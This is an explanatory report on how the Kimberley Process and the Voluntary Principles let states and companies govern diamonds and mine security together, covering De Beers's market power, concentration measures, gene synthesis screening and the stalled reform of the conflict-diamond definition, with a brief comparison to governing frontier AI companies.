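# The Kimberley Process, the Voluntary Principles and the governing of concentrated industries by states and companies together

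## How states and companies came to govern diamonds and mine security together

The Kimberley Process (KP), in operation since January 2003, is a scheme to stop rebel armies from selling rough diamonds to pay for wars. Its member governments trade rough diamonds only with one another, and only with official certificates. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (VPs), which date from 2000, are a code for how oil, gas and mining companies use guards, police and soldiers to protect their sites. Both are hybrid regimes, meaning that states and companies jointly set and administer the rules for an industry, in these cases together with campaign groups.

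In a treaty, states make binding promises to each other, which affect companies only through any laws that follow. In ordinary regulation, a single government writes rules for the firms on its territory. In self-regulation, the firms write the rules and penalise their own members. A hybrid can contain elements of all three. For instance, Kimberley Process governments pass ordinary laws, while the diamond trade runs its own "system of warranties", in which each seller assures the next buyer in writing that the stones are conflict-free.

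Cross-border public–private partnerships have become common, rising from 63 to 435 in about three decades, according to counts cited in *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* (Abbott and Faude 2021). The two political scientists use "hybrid" for the whole cluster of bodies working on a problem such as climate change, but their warning that a soft arrangement can weaken the incentive to make a treaty also applies to single schemes. Some KP negotiators wanted something much closer to a treaty and did not get it.

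### How diamonds paid for two wars

The diamonds at issue were alluvial, meaning that they lie in river gravel where individuals can dig them up with simple tools. Smillie (2005), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, contrasts them with the diamonds in the deep volcanic pipes of Botswana, Canada and Russia. Alluvial diamonds are spread over vast areas, often only a few inches or feet down, and governments have struggled to control the fields since colonial times. Smillie knew the trade well but was not neutral. He wrote for Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group that had helped to expose the trade, and he sat on one of the UN panels that investigated it.

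In Angola the rebels were UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, who restarted the civil war after losing the election of September 1992. The UN Security Council banned arms and fuel sales to UNITA in 1993 and diamond purchases from it in June 1998. The panel behind the UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) then traced how the money moved:

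1. UNITA obtained stones by mining with its own people or with forced recruits, by taking a share of what other diggers found, and by charging buyers a commission to operate in its territory.
2. It packed them into parcels worth, by its own reckoning, $4 million to $5 million each.
3. For weapons, it sought out brokers who accepted diamonds as payment. The broker's valuer and UNITA's valuer agreed on a price, and the parcel changed hands.
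4. For cash, couriers carried stones to a country whose rulers protected them (Burkina Faso, Zaire under President Mobutu, Rwanda after 1998) and met dealers there.
5. The stones ended up in Antwerp, the Belgian centre of the trade, where polishing or mixing made them impossible to trace.

Much of this information came from UNITA defectors whom the Angolan army had taken in at their old ranks, which is a reason for caution. The panel interviewed them with no government officials in the room and used only what at least one other source confirmed.

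Sierra Leone's rebels, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), began their war in 1991 and turned seriously to diamonds from about 1995. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), which contains the findings of a second UN panel, describes a "two pile system": diggers heaped up one pile of gravel for the RUF and one for themselves, and guards also took any large stones from the diggers' pile. Estimates of the RUF's yearly diamond income ranged widely, from $25 million to $125 million, because decades of smuggling had left no reliable production figures. The panel reasoned by analogy that if the RUF dug an eighth of what the country had exported in its best year, it produced 250,000 carats, worth upwards of $50 million. The panel thought the exact figure mattered little, since even the lowest estimate was more than enough to keep the RUF fighting. Most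 of the stones left through Liberia, with the involvement of officials at the highest level there.

### Why the embargoes leaked

Under the 1998 embargo on Angola, other countries could import Angolan diamonds only with a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. The rule was meant to keep UNITA's stones off the market, but smugglers could take them over a border and export them as the neighbour's own production, which needed no Angolan certificate, because nobody can tell which country a diamond came from by examining it. An expert might rule out Namibia as the source of a parcel, Smillie explains, but could hardly say where it did come from, and once a trader has mixed stones from several places even the best expert cannot identify their origins.

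Trade statistics from those years contain many impossible figures. The Gambia mines no diamonds, yet Belgium's recorded imports of "Gambian" rough averaged more than $100 million a year between 1996 and 1999. Customs officers often recorded only a parcel's provenance (the country that last shipped it) and not its origin (the country where it was mined). In 1999 Britain attributed 41 per cent of its rough diamond imports to Switzerland, which officially imported almost none. These figures show how little prevented rebels from selling diamonds, but they do not measure rebel income. The UN Security Council's Sierra Leone panel found that a much larger volume of illicit stones moved under false labels to evade taxes or launder money, and that it could barely distinguish these from rebel diamonds.

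Rebel diamonds also entered the legal trade inside Angola. Almost anyone there could legally own and sell diamonds, and the five licensed exporters relied on subcontractors who worked on commission and had no reason to ask where a stone came from. Rebel and government stones were mixed together by the time they reached the capital, and all of them were exported with genuine certificates. The UN Security Council's Angola panel found "extremely lax" controls in Antwerp, which it attributed largely to fear that stricter rules would drive traders to another city.

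Sierra Leone tried the same approach with better documentation. The Security Council embargoed its rough diamonds in July 2000 and lifted the ban on official exports in October, once the government had numbered certificates on security paper, digital photographs of each package and electronic confirmation on arrival. The panel called the system foolproof for stones that entered it, but the RUF's stones bypassed it and would continue to do so as long as neighbouring countries had no controls. The panel therefore asked for a single certification scheme covering every country.

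### From Kimberley to Interlaken

Talks on such a scheme were already under way. The British campaign group Global Witness had drawn attention to Angola's conflict diamonds at the end of 1998, and Partnership Africa Canada did the same for Sierra Leone in early 2000. In May 2000 South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, called governments, companies and campaign groups to a meeting in Kimberley, the town where the country's diamond industry began. Botswana and Namibia, which also had large legitimate diamond industries to protect, sent many representatives. So did the industry, which had mostly ignored the subject until then. De Beers, which dominated rough diamond sales, stood to lose a great deal if shoppers came to associate diamonds in general with war.

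The meeting took the Angolan certificate as its starting point. Certificates from one country had failed because its diamonds could leave through another. Every country that mined, traded or polished diamonds would therefore have to issue certificates, require them from others, and control its internal trade well enough to make its certificates reliable.

The participants expected to finish in months but needed two and a half years and about a dozen meetings. The United States, Russia and China were hostile at first, mainly over cost, workload and interference with trade. The industry wanted the cheapest and least intrusive system possible. Campaign groups wanted a legally binding agreement with independent monitoring, but most governments wanted neither. The UN General Assembly endorsed the effort in December 2000 with resolution 55/56. *Kimberley Process (2000–present)* (UN University Centre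 for Policy Research, 2026) explains that the Assembly took the matter up because the Security Council can impose sanctions over a particular war but has no mandate to write global trade rules.

Governments settled the text at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and the scheme started the following January. Campaigners had lost on most of their main demands. The agreement was not binding, and countries could be inspected only with their consent. Campaigners and the industry had negotiated as equals but were reduced to observers. The campaigners stayed in the scheme despite this. According to Smillie, they could try to strengthen the weak agreement from inside, whereas walking out would probably have destroyed it and led to a consumer boycott that would have hurt hundreds of thousands of innocent miners and polishers.

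Governments joined the Kimberley Process at Interlaken by a show of hands, without signing anything. The scheme gets its force from a rule that members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. Although joining is voluntary, a country that wants a diamond business has little choice. The rule also discriminates between trading partners, which raised a problem under world trade law. Switzerland and others proposed to go ahead without permission and deal with any objections later. Canada, the United States and nine other governments preferred to request a waiver first, and a World Trade Organization council recommended it in February 2003.

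### The parts of the Kimberley Process

The governments that belong to the KP are its *participants*, and they make the decisions. The European Union counts as a single participant. Industry and civil society groups are *observers*. They cannot vote, but they can put items on the agenda under the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure* (2003). The industry's main representative is the World Diamond Council, which mining firms, traders and jewellers formed for this purpose in 2000.

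The founding document of the Kimberley Process (2017) defines *conflict diamonds* as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments. The definition does not cover violence by a government's own forces, and members have argued over it for years. Every exported shipment must travel in a tamper-resistant container with a *KP certificate*, a forgery-resistant government document that lists details including the weight, value, exporter and importer. It also names the country of origin, unless the parcel combines stones from several countries, in which case a *mixed-origin certificate* is used and no single country is named.

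The KP does not bind states under international law, but each participant turns its rules into law at home, and that law binds traders. The European Union did so by regulation in December 2002, treating its whole territory as one area without internal borders. Almost every serious participant had to pass new legislation, and in most cases a trader who breaks it loses the stones and faces fines or prison.

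All participants and observers in the Kimberley Process (KP) meet at least once a year in a *plenary*. The chair rotates annually, and each year's vice-chair takes over the following year. Between meetings, the standing groups listed on the KP's governance page do the work. Working groups handle monitoring, statistics, technical questions about diamonds, and small-scale alluvial mining. One committee deals with membership and the choice of chairs, and another with rules and procedures. Participants also inspect each other through routine *review visits*, and through *review missions* when there are signs of serious non-compliance. Industry and civil society representatives join the visiting teams (Davidson 2016, *The Lion that Didn't Roar*). The KP began with no secretariat, staff or budget, but now has a small secretariat in Gaborone, Botswana.

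Kimberley Process decisions require consensus. The founding document's only remedy for a lack of consensus is for the chair to hold consultations, so in practice any participant can block a decision. Even routine business can stall. The 2025 plenary in Dubai ended without agreement on who would chair the scheme in 2026, according to the trade magazine JCK. India eventually became chair.

The 2026 plenary in New Delhi ended in early December. Ghana was named chair for 2027, and Armenia was chosen as vice-chair. The news agency IANS reports in *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) that the KP now has 60 participants representing 86 countries. This matches the Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026), which includes 59 states and the EU, with its 27 members.

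### The Voluntary Principles, and the comparison with AI

The VPs address the risk that guards, police or soldiers protecting a mine or oilfield in a violent region will beat or shoot local people. The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, and the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, launched them in 2000 as guidance to companies on how to prevent this. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) belong to the Voluntary Principles Initiative (VPI), which promotes the code and, according to the UK Government's *2024 UK annual report on the Voluntary Principles* (2025), helps members to learn from each other and solve problems jointly. The code has no certificate system, and customs officers do not turn away oil or copper because a company ignored it.

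The KP places its duties on states, which then bind traders by law, so a diamond dealer in Antwerp or Mumbai must comply without having agreed to anything. The VPs address companies directly and depend on their willingness to join and comply. One reason for this approach is that international human rights law does not generally require a state to regulate what its companies do abroad, a gap the UK Government describes in the same report. The government of the country where the mine lies could regulate them, but its own police or soldiers may be the ones causing the harm.

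Artificial intelligence raises a similar question of who should write the rules. A few firms, the *frontier AI companies*, train the most capable general-purpose models. A serious failure could do very great harm, and no treaty sets common rules for how these firms train and test their models. Much of the existing governance began as company promises, including the *frontier safety framework*, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Abbott and Faude list AI among the fields that a mixture of public and private bodies governs. The diamond and mining regimes started from much the same position, with a few powerful companies and governments unwilling to sign a treaty, and they now have a record of more than twenty years to study.

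## Checking whether a few companies control the problem

When a few firms dominate an industry, such as diamonds, AI models or the chips that AI runs on, governments can save a great deal of effort by regulating through them. This works only if those firms also control whatever causes the harm. De Beers sold most of the world's rough diamonds in the 1990s, but the diamonds that paid for the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone came mainly from river gravel that De Beers did not own or guard.

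### What concentration did for the negotiations

The political scientist Virginia Haufler (2009), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, argues that states, companies and activists agreed on the KP quickly in large part because the diamond industry was so concentrated. She adds that people had also begun to expect companies to answer for the effects of their trade and outside powers to act against civil wars. She doubts that the scheme can serve as a model for other minerals that finance fighting, because the diamond market is so unusual. She thinks the scheme's potential strength lies in state border controls, which weak governments were already undermining, so her account uses concentration to explain how the KP came about rather than how well it works.

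De Beers's dominance of the diamond trade gave campaigners a single company to target. *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade* (Bieri, 2009), which draws on more than 20 interviews with officials from governments, companies and campaign groups, describes the company's power as an opportunity for the campaign rather than an obstacle. The talks still took two and a half years, and many of the delays were unrelated to the number of companies selling diamonds. *Precious Stones, Black Gold and the Extractive Industries* (Kantz, 2008) reports that Israel and China opposed strong monitoring, that the United States, Canada and Japan worried about world trade law, and that China delayed the launch over the status of Taiwan. Concentration seems to explain why the industry joined early better than it explains how fast governments then moved.

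Kantz supports Haufler's doubt about copying the scheme. She compares the KP with the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which deals with the money that governments receive from oil, gas and mining. She finds that only the KP acquired rules "with teeth", partly because the two industries had such different structures. Smillie (2002), in *Dirty Diamonds*, is less convinced that diamonds are special. Their small size and high price make them easy to smuggle, but he thinks it mattered more that rebels could get at them because the state had lost control of the fields. Other minerals also lie in collapsed states. On this view, the unusual part of the diamond trade was the selling end, where one firm had both the means and a motive to act.

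### Why De Beers wanted certificates

In 2001 De Beers asked European regulators for permission to open jewellery shops with the luxury group LVMH, and the regulators had to judge how dominant De Beers was. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 July 2001* (2001) puts its share of rough diamond sales at 60 to 65 per cent, down from the 85 to 90 per cent it had held for most of a century. JCK's *EU Clears De Beers LVMH Venture* gives a figure for about 1990, Kantz gives one for 2008, and Murdock's *Polishing Up the Diamond Trade* (2021) cites an industry analyst's estimate for 2018.

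| Period | De Beers's share of rough diamond sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 20th century | 85–90% | European Commission |
| About 1990 | Nearly 85% | JCK |
| About 2000 | 60–65% | European Commission |
| 2008 | 45% | Kantz |
| 2018 | 37% | Murdock |

These are shares of sales, not of mining, because De Beers also sold stones for other producers. The latest estimate is eight years old, and the share may have changed since.

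Gems make up only about 17 per cent of the diamonds mined but more than 80 per cent of their value, according to Kantz, and people buy gems for what they stand for. De Beers had created much of that meaning. From the late 1930s, it and its public relations agency persuaded Americans that an engagement called for a diamond ring, and they made the custom seem much older than it was. By 2000 the company was spending about $200 million a year on advertising. The European Commission found that the emotions people attached to diamonds made other gemstones a poor substitute. This protected De Beers only as long as those emotions were pleasant. People can do without an engagement ring that reminds them of the amputations in Sierra Leone, whereas motorists still need petrol even after learning that oil has paid for a war.

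The diamond industry feared going out of favour as fur had in the mid-1990s. In November 1999 De Beers released a statement in which Nelson Mandela asked campaigners not to damage a vital industry with boycotts. Campaigners never called for a boycott, but they kept the industry aware that one was possible. In 2001 the charity World Vision commissioned a television advertisement in which Martin Sheen, who played the president in *The West Wing*, warned that buying a diamond might support terrorism abroad. It is unclear whether shoppers were turning away. Newspapers reported a sharp fall in sales before Christmas 2000, but a report two years later found consumers largely unaffected. De Beers had changed course by March 2000, before the reported fall, so it acted on the fear of a loss.

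De Beers acted partly out of fear, but Kantz also describes several commercial reasons for supporting certificates, which came out of a review by the first management consultants the company had hired. To keep prices high as new producers appeared, De Beers had been holding back its own stones and buying up other people's, and its stockpile had doubled to $5 billion. Certificates would keep some of the competing supply off the market. De Beers could easily certify its own stones, which came from mines in South Africa, Botswana and Namibia. It was also about to launch a brand mark which, according to the European Commission, would indicate that a diamond had conflict-free origins. Finally, it wanted better relations with the authorities in the United States, its largest market, where unresolved price-fixing charges barred it from operating.

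Small dealers had none of these reasons. In June 2000 De Beers's chairman, Nicky Oppenheimer, and its managing director, Gary Ralfe, wrote to the heads of diamond exchanges and trade associations around the world. They called for a common response and urged the exchanges to expel anyone who traded in conflict diamonds. The following month the World Diamond Congress met in Antwerp, devoted almost its whole agenda to conflict diamonds and created the World Diamond Council.

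Sources disagree about how united the industry was behind the new council. Bieri quotes Smillie's view that uniting thousands of family businesses was hardly a problem with a leader the size of De Beers willing to engage. Kantz found a rift. The dealers worked on thin margins, were unknown to the public, and expected certificates to cost more than they could afford. Later events fit her account better. UN reports named several companies that had imported diamonds into Belgium under false declarations. The exchanges had threatened to expel such traders, but Smillie records no consequence beyond a letter of reprimand. Industry leaders said that the companies had broken no law and could sue if expelled.

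### Measuring the market against the harm

Economists commonly measure concentration in two ways. The *four-firm share* is the combined market share of the four largest sellers. The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of every seller's squared percentage share. It runs from almost zero, when there are many tiny sellers, to 10,000, when there is only one. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A single firm with 60 per cent of the market adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10 per cent each add 600 in total. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

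De Beers's share and a trade magazine's production figures, which Smillie reprints, allow an approximate calculation for 2000. The figures value that year's rough diamonds at $7.5 billion and divide the total by country. Most of the countries outside De Beers's system each had one company that sold most of their diamonds.

| Seller | Basis for the estimate | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
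| De Beers | Lower end of the European Commission's range | 60 | 3,600 |
| Alrosa | Half of Russia's $1.6 billion (De Beers sold the rest) | 11 | 121 |
| Angolan Selling Corporation | Angola's $0.7 billion | 9 | 81 |
| BHP | Canada's $0.4 billion | 5 | 25 |
| Rio Tinto | Australia's $0.3 billion | 4 | 16 |
| All others | The remainder, in many small hands | 11 | About 0 |

The four-firm share is 85 per cent and the Herfindahl index is about 3,840. If De Beers's share is set at 65 per cent, they rise to 90 per cent and about 4,470. The smaller shares are rough estimates. For example, BHP sold some of its stones through De Beers, and smugglers took a good part of Angola's. But De Beers alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the index, so errors in the smaller shares hardly affect it. The market was extremely concentrated by either measure.

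Estimates of conflict diamonds' share of world production were much less certain. Andrew Coxon, then head of diamond buying at De Beers, put it at 3.7 per cent in 1999. He multiplied carats by price for each war: 433,000 carats at $300 a carat for Angola, 350,000 at $200 for Sierra Leone and 194,000 at $180 for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Smillie noticed that the Angolan stones come to $130 million, not the $150 million Coxon wrote down, which lowers the share to about 3.5 per cent. A UN report of April 2001 estimated UNITA's smuggling in 1999 at $300 million or more. Replacing Coxon's Angolan figure with $300 million would raise the share to about 6 per cent. Global Witness's estimate, which Bieri cites, was about 15 per cent for the mid to late 1990s.

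These figures cover different years, and De Beers had as much reason to estimate low as campaigners had to estimate high. Nobody could reliably separate rebel stones from ordinary contraband, and Smillie estimates that at least 20 per cent of the trade was illicit in some way. Between 1994 and 1999, Belgium's recorded diamond imports from five West African countries exceeded those countries' recorded exports by an average of $663 million a year, which equals about a tenth of world production. Smillie adds about 5 per cent each for Angola and Congo-Brazzaville, along with thefts from mines elsewhere, and concedes that he may have counted some stones twice.

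All the estimates of conflict diamonds are small enough to fit within the share of the market that the largest firms did not hold. If the top four sellers had 85 to 90 per cent, the rest had 10 to 15 per cent, which is roughly Global Witness's figure and several times Coxon's. Even with an index of 4,000, rebels could therefore have sold all their stones without the help of a large company. The way diamonds were mined also suggests that this was possible. Kantz estimates that about a quarter of world output came from West and Central Africa and Latin America, mostly from riverbeds, where individual diggers and small companies collected the stones and sold them to middlemen.

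De Beers took part in this trade by buying stones on the open market to support prices. In its 1996 annual report, it said it had managed to buy much of a growing outflow of Angolan diamonds. UNITA controlled most of Angola's diamond areas at the time. If De Beers had been the rebels' only buyer, it could have ended their sales by itself. It stopped buying Angolan diamonds in October 1999 and, according to the European Commission, gave up open-market buying altogether in 2000 to avoid stones from war zones as far as possible. Yet the head of the Angolan Selling Corporation estimated that smugglers took between $350 million and $420 million worth of diamonds out of the country in 2000. His figure mixes rebel stones with other contraband, so it can't be used to work out how much income UNITA lost when De Beers withdrew. But his estimate does imply that other buyers were ready to take smuggled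 stones worth about 5 per cent of world production.

### What De Beers's decline did to the industry's influence

By the time the KP was running, De Beers had lost much of its control of the trade. A European Commission question-and-answer note from the mid-2000s, *De Beers maakt banden met diamantleverancier Alrosa losser*, puts De Beers's market share at more than 40 per cent and Alrosa's at more than 20, with Rio Tinto, BHP Billiton and Aber below 10 per cent each. The first two shares add at least 2,000 points to the Herfindahl index, so the market was still highly concentrated, though less so than in 2000.

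De Beers's authority over dealers had come from its control of supply. It sold boxes of mixed stones at fixed prices to a select list of buyers, known as sightholders, and anyone who displeased it risked losing their place. Under its new strategy it cut the list from about 120 to 85 and launched its own brand, which led many dealers to suspect that its enthusiasm for certificates was also self-interested. Dealers could also buy from other suppliers. Lev Leviev, a former De Beers client, had set up the Angolan Selling Corporation with the Angolan government after De Beers left the country. Kantz concludes that De Beers could no longer force the trade to follow it and had to rely on persuasion.

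This reduced what the industry could deliver to the KP. The World Diamond Council could speak for the trade at meetings, but it had no dominant supplier behind it to cut off dealers who ignored the rules. Kantz found that large mining companies complied fully with the industry's system of warranties while retailers fell short. Governments had the votes and the customs officers, but De Beers kept close ties to some of them. Botswana's government owned 15 per cent of the company and half of its Botswanan mining business, and Namibia's government owned half of its Namibian one. Both countries are KP participants, so De Beers may have had more influence than its market share suggests.

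Meessen (2015), in *Kimberley as a Means of Promoting Good Governance*, claims that De Beers used the scheme to secure its near monopoly for another decade or so. The sales figures contradict this, since the company's share had fallen to 45 per cent by 2008, although the certificates may have slowed the decline.

### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene synthesis offers a closer match between the large firms and the harm. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could try to buy the parts from them. In November 2009 five suppliers (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they had 80 per cent of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures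 to counter bioterrorism* (2009). They promised to screen every order under a common protocol. The trade magazine GEN reported that they also agreed to keep records for at least eight years and reserved the right to refuse orders and notify the authorities. Members check the customer as well as the DNA sequence.

If the five founders had each held 16 per cent of the market, they would have contributed 1,280 points to the Herfindahl index, about a third of the figure for diamonds in 2000. Their actual contribution was higher if one was much larger than the rest. But a less concentrated industry can be easier to govern through its leading firms when, as here, those firms make the dangerous item themselves and can refuse to sell it.

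Governments have mostly advised companies to screen orders rather than required them to. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance, which the consortium's protocol closely mirrors, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. In February 2026 AEI still described screening as something that many major companies choose to do, and credited the consortium with the majority of the world's capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organisation that also works on biological dangers. Its *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* puts the members' share at about 80 per cent, the same as the founders' in 2009, and notes that most countries do not require companies to screen. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened,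 which would be true if firms outside the consortium received a fifth of all orders and screened none of them.

Covering 80 per cent of supply achieves less here than it would for diamonds. An army needs a continuing income, and each parcel of diamonds it cannot sell reduces that income, even if Sierra Leone's rebels could have fought on with a fraction of theirs. A person planning an attack may need only one successful order and, if one company refuses, can try another that does not screen.

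### Who could cause the harm without the large firms?

Anyone designing a regime around an industry's largest firms can first ask who could still cause the harm if all those firms behaved perfectly. In the diamond trade in 2000, any armed group that held a gravel field and could reach a border could still cause it. No promise by De Beers could change that, so the KP had to work through governments. With synthetic DNA, the remaining risk is a customer who finds a supplier that does not screen, and the remedy is a law requiring suppliers outside the consortium to screen as its members already do.

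The designer also needs to ask how much harm those people could do. If they could do enough to matter, a voluntary agreement among the leading firms will not prevent it, however large the firms' combined share. The amount of harm they could do can also change quickly as new suppliers appear. De Beers's share of sales, for example, fell by roughly 20 percentage points in about a decade.

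## Defining what is banned, and being able to change it

Because the KP works through governments, it could ban only what those governments agreed to call a conflict diamond. Their definition closely fits the rebels of Angola and Sierra Leone but leaves out violence by governments. Members have tried several times to widen it, most recently in December 2026. Each attempt has failed, partly because a handful of members can block any change.

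### What the definition covers

The wording comes from the UN General Assembly's resolution 55/56, which the trade publication Rapaport quotes in *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025). A rough diamond counts as a conflict diamond only if three things are true:

1. "Rebel movements or their allies" use it.
2. They use it to finance a conflict.
3. The conflict is "aimed at undermining legitimate governments".

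UNITA's diamonds met all three conditions. But if soldiers drive diggers off a gravel field and sell the stones, the first condition is not met because the soldiers are not rebels, no matter how many people they killed. A private guard who shoots a trespasser at a licensed mine is not a rebel either, and the mine's diamonds are not paying for a war. A criminal gang that forces villagers to dig may not be trying to overthrow a government.

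Russia mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32 per cent of world output, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026), and the Russian state controls the main producer, Alrosa. Any diamond revenue that pays for the invasion of Ukraine finances a conflict against a legitimate government, which meets the second and third conditions. But the Russian government is not a rebel movement, so the first condition is not met and Russian stones still travel with KP certificates.

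The rest of the founding document also assumes that the wrongdoers are rebels. The Kimberley Process encourages governments that suspect rebels of mining diamonds on their territory to identify the areas and inform the other participants, but it has no matching recommendation for fields controlled by a government's own army. Davidson notes that when Zimbabwean police and soldiers killed diggers at Marange, members disagreed about whether the stones were conflict diamonds. The definition also affects how successful the scheme looks. The KP estimates that conflict diamonds have fallen to 1 per cent of the market, but IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) points out that this figure counts only stones that finance rebels.

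### Why governments stopped at rebels

The definition of conflict diamonds covered only those that financed rebels, so it required little of the governments that had to accept it. Angola and Sierra Leone were already at war with these rebels, and importing countries could refuse the rebels' diamonds without accusing another government of wrongdoing.

Including armies and police would have been much harder, because the exporting government issues the certificate. An official would have had to refuse to certify stones that the government's own soldiers had seized. If the official certified them anyway, other members would have had to judge that government's conduct and close their markets to it. The negotiators also needed nearly every producing country to join, since smugglers had defeated the Angolan embargo by going through countries without controls. They therefore had a strong reason to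 settle for wording that every producer could accept.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the result to the UN General Assembly in *EU Statement* as a mandate "deeply rooted in the full respect of State sovereignty". The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups in the scheme, more bluntly calls the KP a tool that mainly protects governments. In the same statement, published by the trade site Gems2Jewellery as *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*, the coalition names government forces, private security companies and mercenaries as the main perpetrators of violence in diamond areas today. The coalition campaigns on this issue and gives no figures, but African producers agree with part of its diagnosis. Ellah Muchemwa, executive director of the African Diamond Producers Association (ADPA), told the trade magazine JCK that there are fewer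 rebel movements now than when the KP began.

The founding document provides for periodic reviews, starting within three years, in which reviewers are supposed to consider whether conflict diamonds still pose enough of a threat to justify the scheme. The founders therefore allowed for the possibility that the problem would disappear, but made no special provision for it to change form. A new definition has to go through the same procedure as any other amendment.

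### How sixty governments decide

The founding document of the Kimberley Process requires consensus but does not define it or specify what happens if the chair's consultations fail. To amend the document, a participant normally has to submit a written proposal at least ninety days before the annual plenary. The chair circulates the proposal and puts it on the agenda, and participants must approve it by consensus.

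People involved in the KP have understood consensus in at least three ways. Under strict unanimity, every member has to approve, and Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* describes the rule this way. Diplomats often use a weaker test, under which a proposal passes if nobody present objects. IDEX Online's phrase "not a single dissenting voice" comes close to this. The weaker test also fits what happened at the 2025 plenary. The United States was absent and Japan gave no opinion, yet the ADPA named neither among the countries that had stopped the proposal.

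Under the third reading, the chair can go ahead over a few objections. Davidson recounts that at a meeting in Kinshasa in June 2011, the chair endorsed sales of diamonds from Marange without consensus among participants, and the campaign groups walked out. Loosening the consensus rule therefore does not always make a scheme stricter. Reformers often blame the veto for the KP's weakness, but here the chair ignored the veto to let disputed diamonds through.

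The rule is hard to satisfy when there are many participants. Suppose that each of 60 participants has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and that each decides independently. The chance that none objects is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so about one proposal in 22 would pass. With only eight participants, the chance would be 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. For 60 participants to have an even chance of agreeing, each one's chance of objecting would have to fall to about 1.1 per cent.

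Governments do not decide independently, though, because they consult their allies and often object for the same reasons. The EU's 27 countries already act as one participant. If each had a separate 5 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would have only a 25 per cent chance of getting past them all. If the whole membership behaved like eight blocs, each with the same 5 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would have a 66 per cent chance of passing. Members can also redraft a proposal until the objections stop. The calculation therefore understates the chance of agreement on routine business, and the KP does pass some measures. For example, the 2019 plenary agreed to an American proposal to restructure controls on exports from the Central African Republic.

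The calculation is probably too optimistic about the definition, because one group of members refuses any wording that includes state forces and another refuses any wording that leaves them out. As long as both hold firm, the chance of agreement is zero whether the KP has 60 members or eight.

Ian Smillie, the campaigner and former UN investigator, proposed in 2010 that the KP vote instead, requiring a majority for most decisions and 75 per cent for serious ones. If all 60 participants voted, a serious decision would need 45 in favour, so 16 objections would block it. In the example above, where three participants object on average, the chance of 16 or more objecting is far below one in a million.

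### The attempts of 2018 to 2023

At the 2017 plenary in Brisbane, members committed to reform. The following year in Brussels, the Civil Society Coalition, the World Diamond Council (WDC) and Canada proposed a wider definition. It covered systematic and widespread violence, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour and violations of the laws of war. It also covered the illicit financing of "private and public security forces", which would have included soldiers and police as well as company guards. Canada's role was important because only participants can propose amendments, and the other two groups were observers.

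The plenary hardly discussed the substance. According to the campaigners' account, published by IPIS, a Belgian research institute that takes part in the coalition, members spent hours arguing over whether the KP should discuss such matters at all. They finally agreed to acknowledge that proposals had been made and to invite more. Opponents could block the wording by withholding consent to discuss it.

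The review ended in New Delhi in November 2019. Stephane Fischler, then president of the WDC, thought agreement was very close, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, but the plenary did not reach it. IDEX Online reports that African governments at the time mainly wanted to preserve state sovereignty and keep political conflicts out of the KP. The coalition concluded in IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) that members had agreed only on insignificant changes to the scheme's scope and governance.

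The industry could change its own rules without waiting for governments. Engineering News' *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope* reports that the WDC strengthened its system of warranties while the talks on the definition were failing. That could raise the standard for traders who took the warranties seriously, but it gave customs officers no new grounds for stopping a shipment.

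Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the question more urgent and harder to settle. Fischler's successor, Edward Asscher, told the plenary in Gaborone that year that failing to agree on a definition was "not an option", but members did not agree on one. The 2023 plenary, at Victoria Falls in Zimbabwe, failed to produce a final communiqué, the agreed statement of what a meeting has decided and left open. *Useless, Irrelevant, Not Fit for Purpose* (Jeffay, 2023) reports that the coalition's observers walked out.

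### The African producers' wording

The next serious attempt came from governments that had resisted the earlier ones. In May 2025 the ADPA, with 15 member countries, submitted its own text at a KP meeting in Dubai. The WDC welcomed it as a breakthrough, according to Gems2Jewellery's *KP Progresses in Expanding Conflict Definition* (2025). The Civil Society Coalition praised the ADPA's effort but did not see a breakthrough, because members still could not name or properly discuss the worst offenders.

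*Conflict Diamonds* (Jeffay, 2025) quotes the ADPA's wording, which covers armed groups, non-state armed groups, and "UN Security Council-sanctioned individuals and entities and their allies" rather than rebels alone. Under the third condition, undermining a legitimate government becomes one example of a prohibited purpose instead of a requirement, so diamonds that pay for a war between two militias would count as conflict diamonds. The wording also mentions the well-being of diamond communities.

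By the November plenary, the version under discussion explicitly covered mercenaries, criminal networks, and private military and security companies, according to the WDC's description in *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025). It also added "systematic or widespread violence" to the conduct the KP would address. If that description is right, the text covered two of the three groups the coalition had named in May as the main perpetrators, but still left out government forces.

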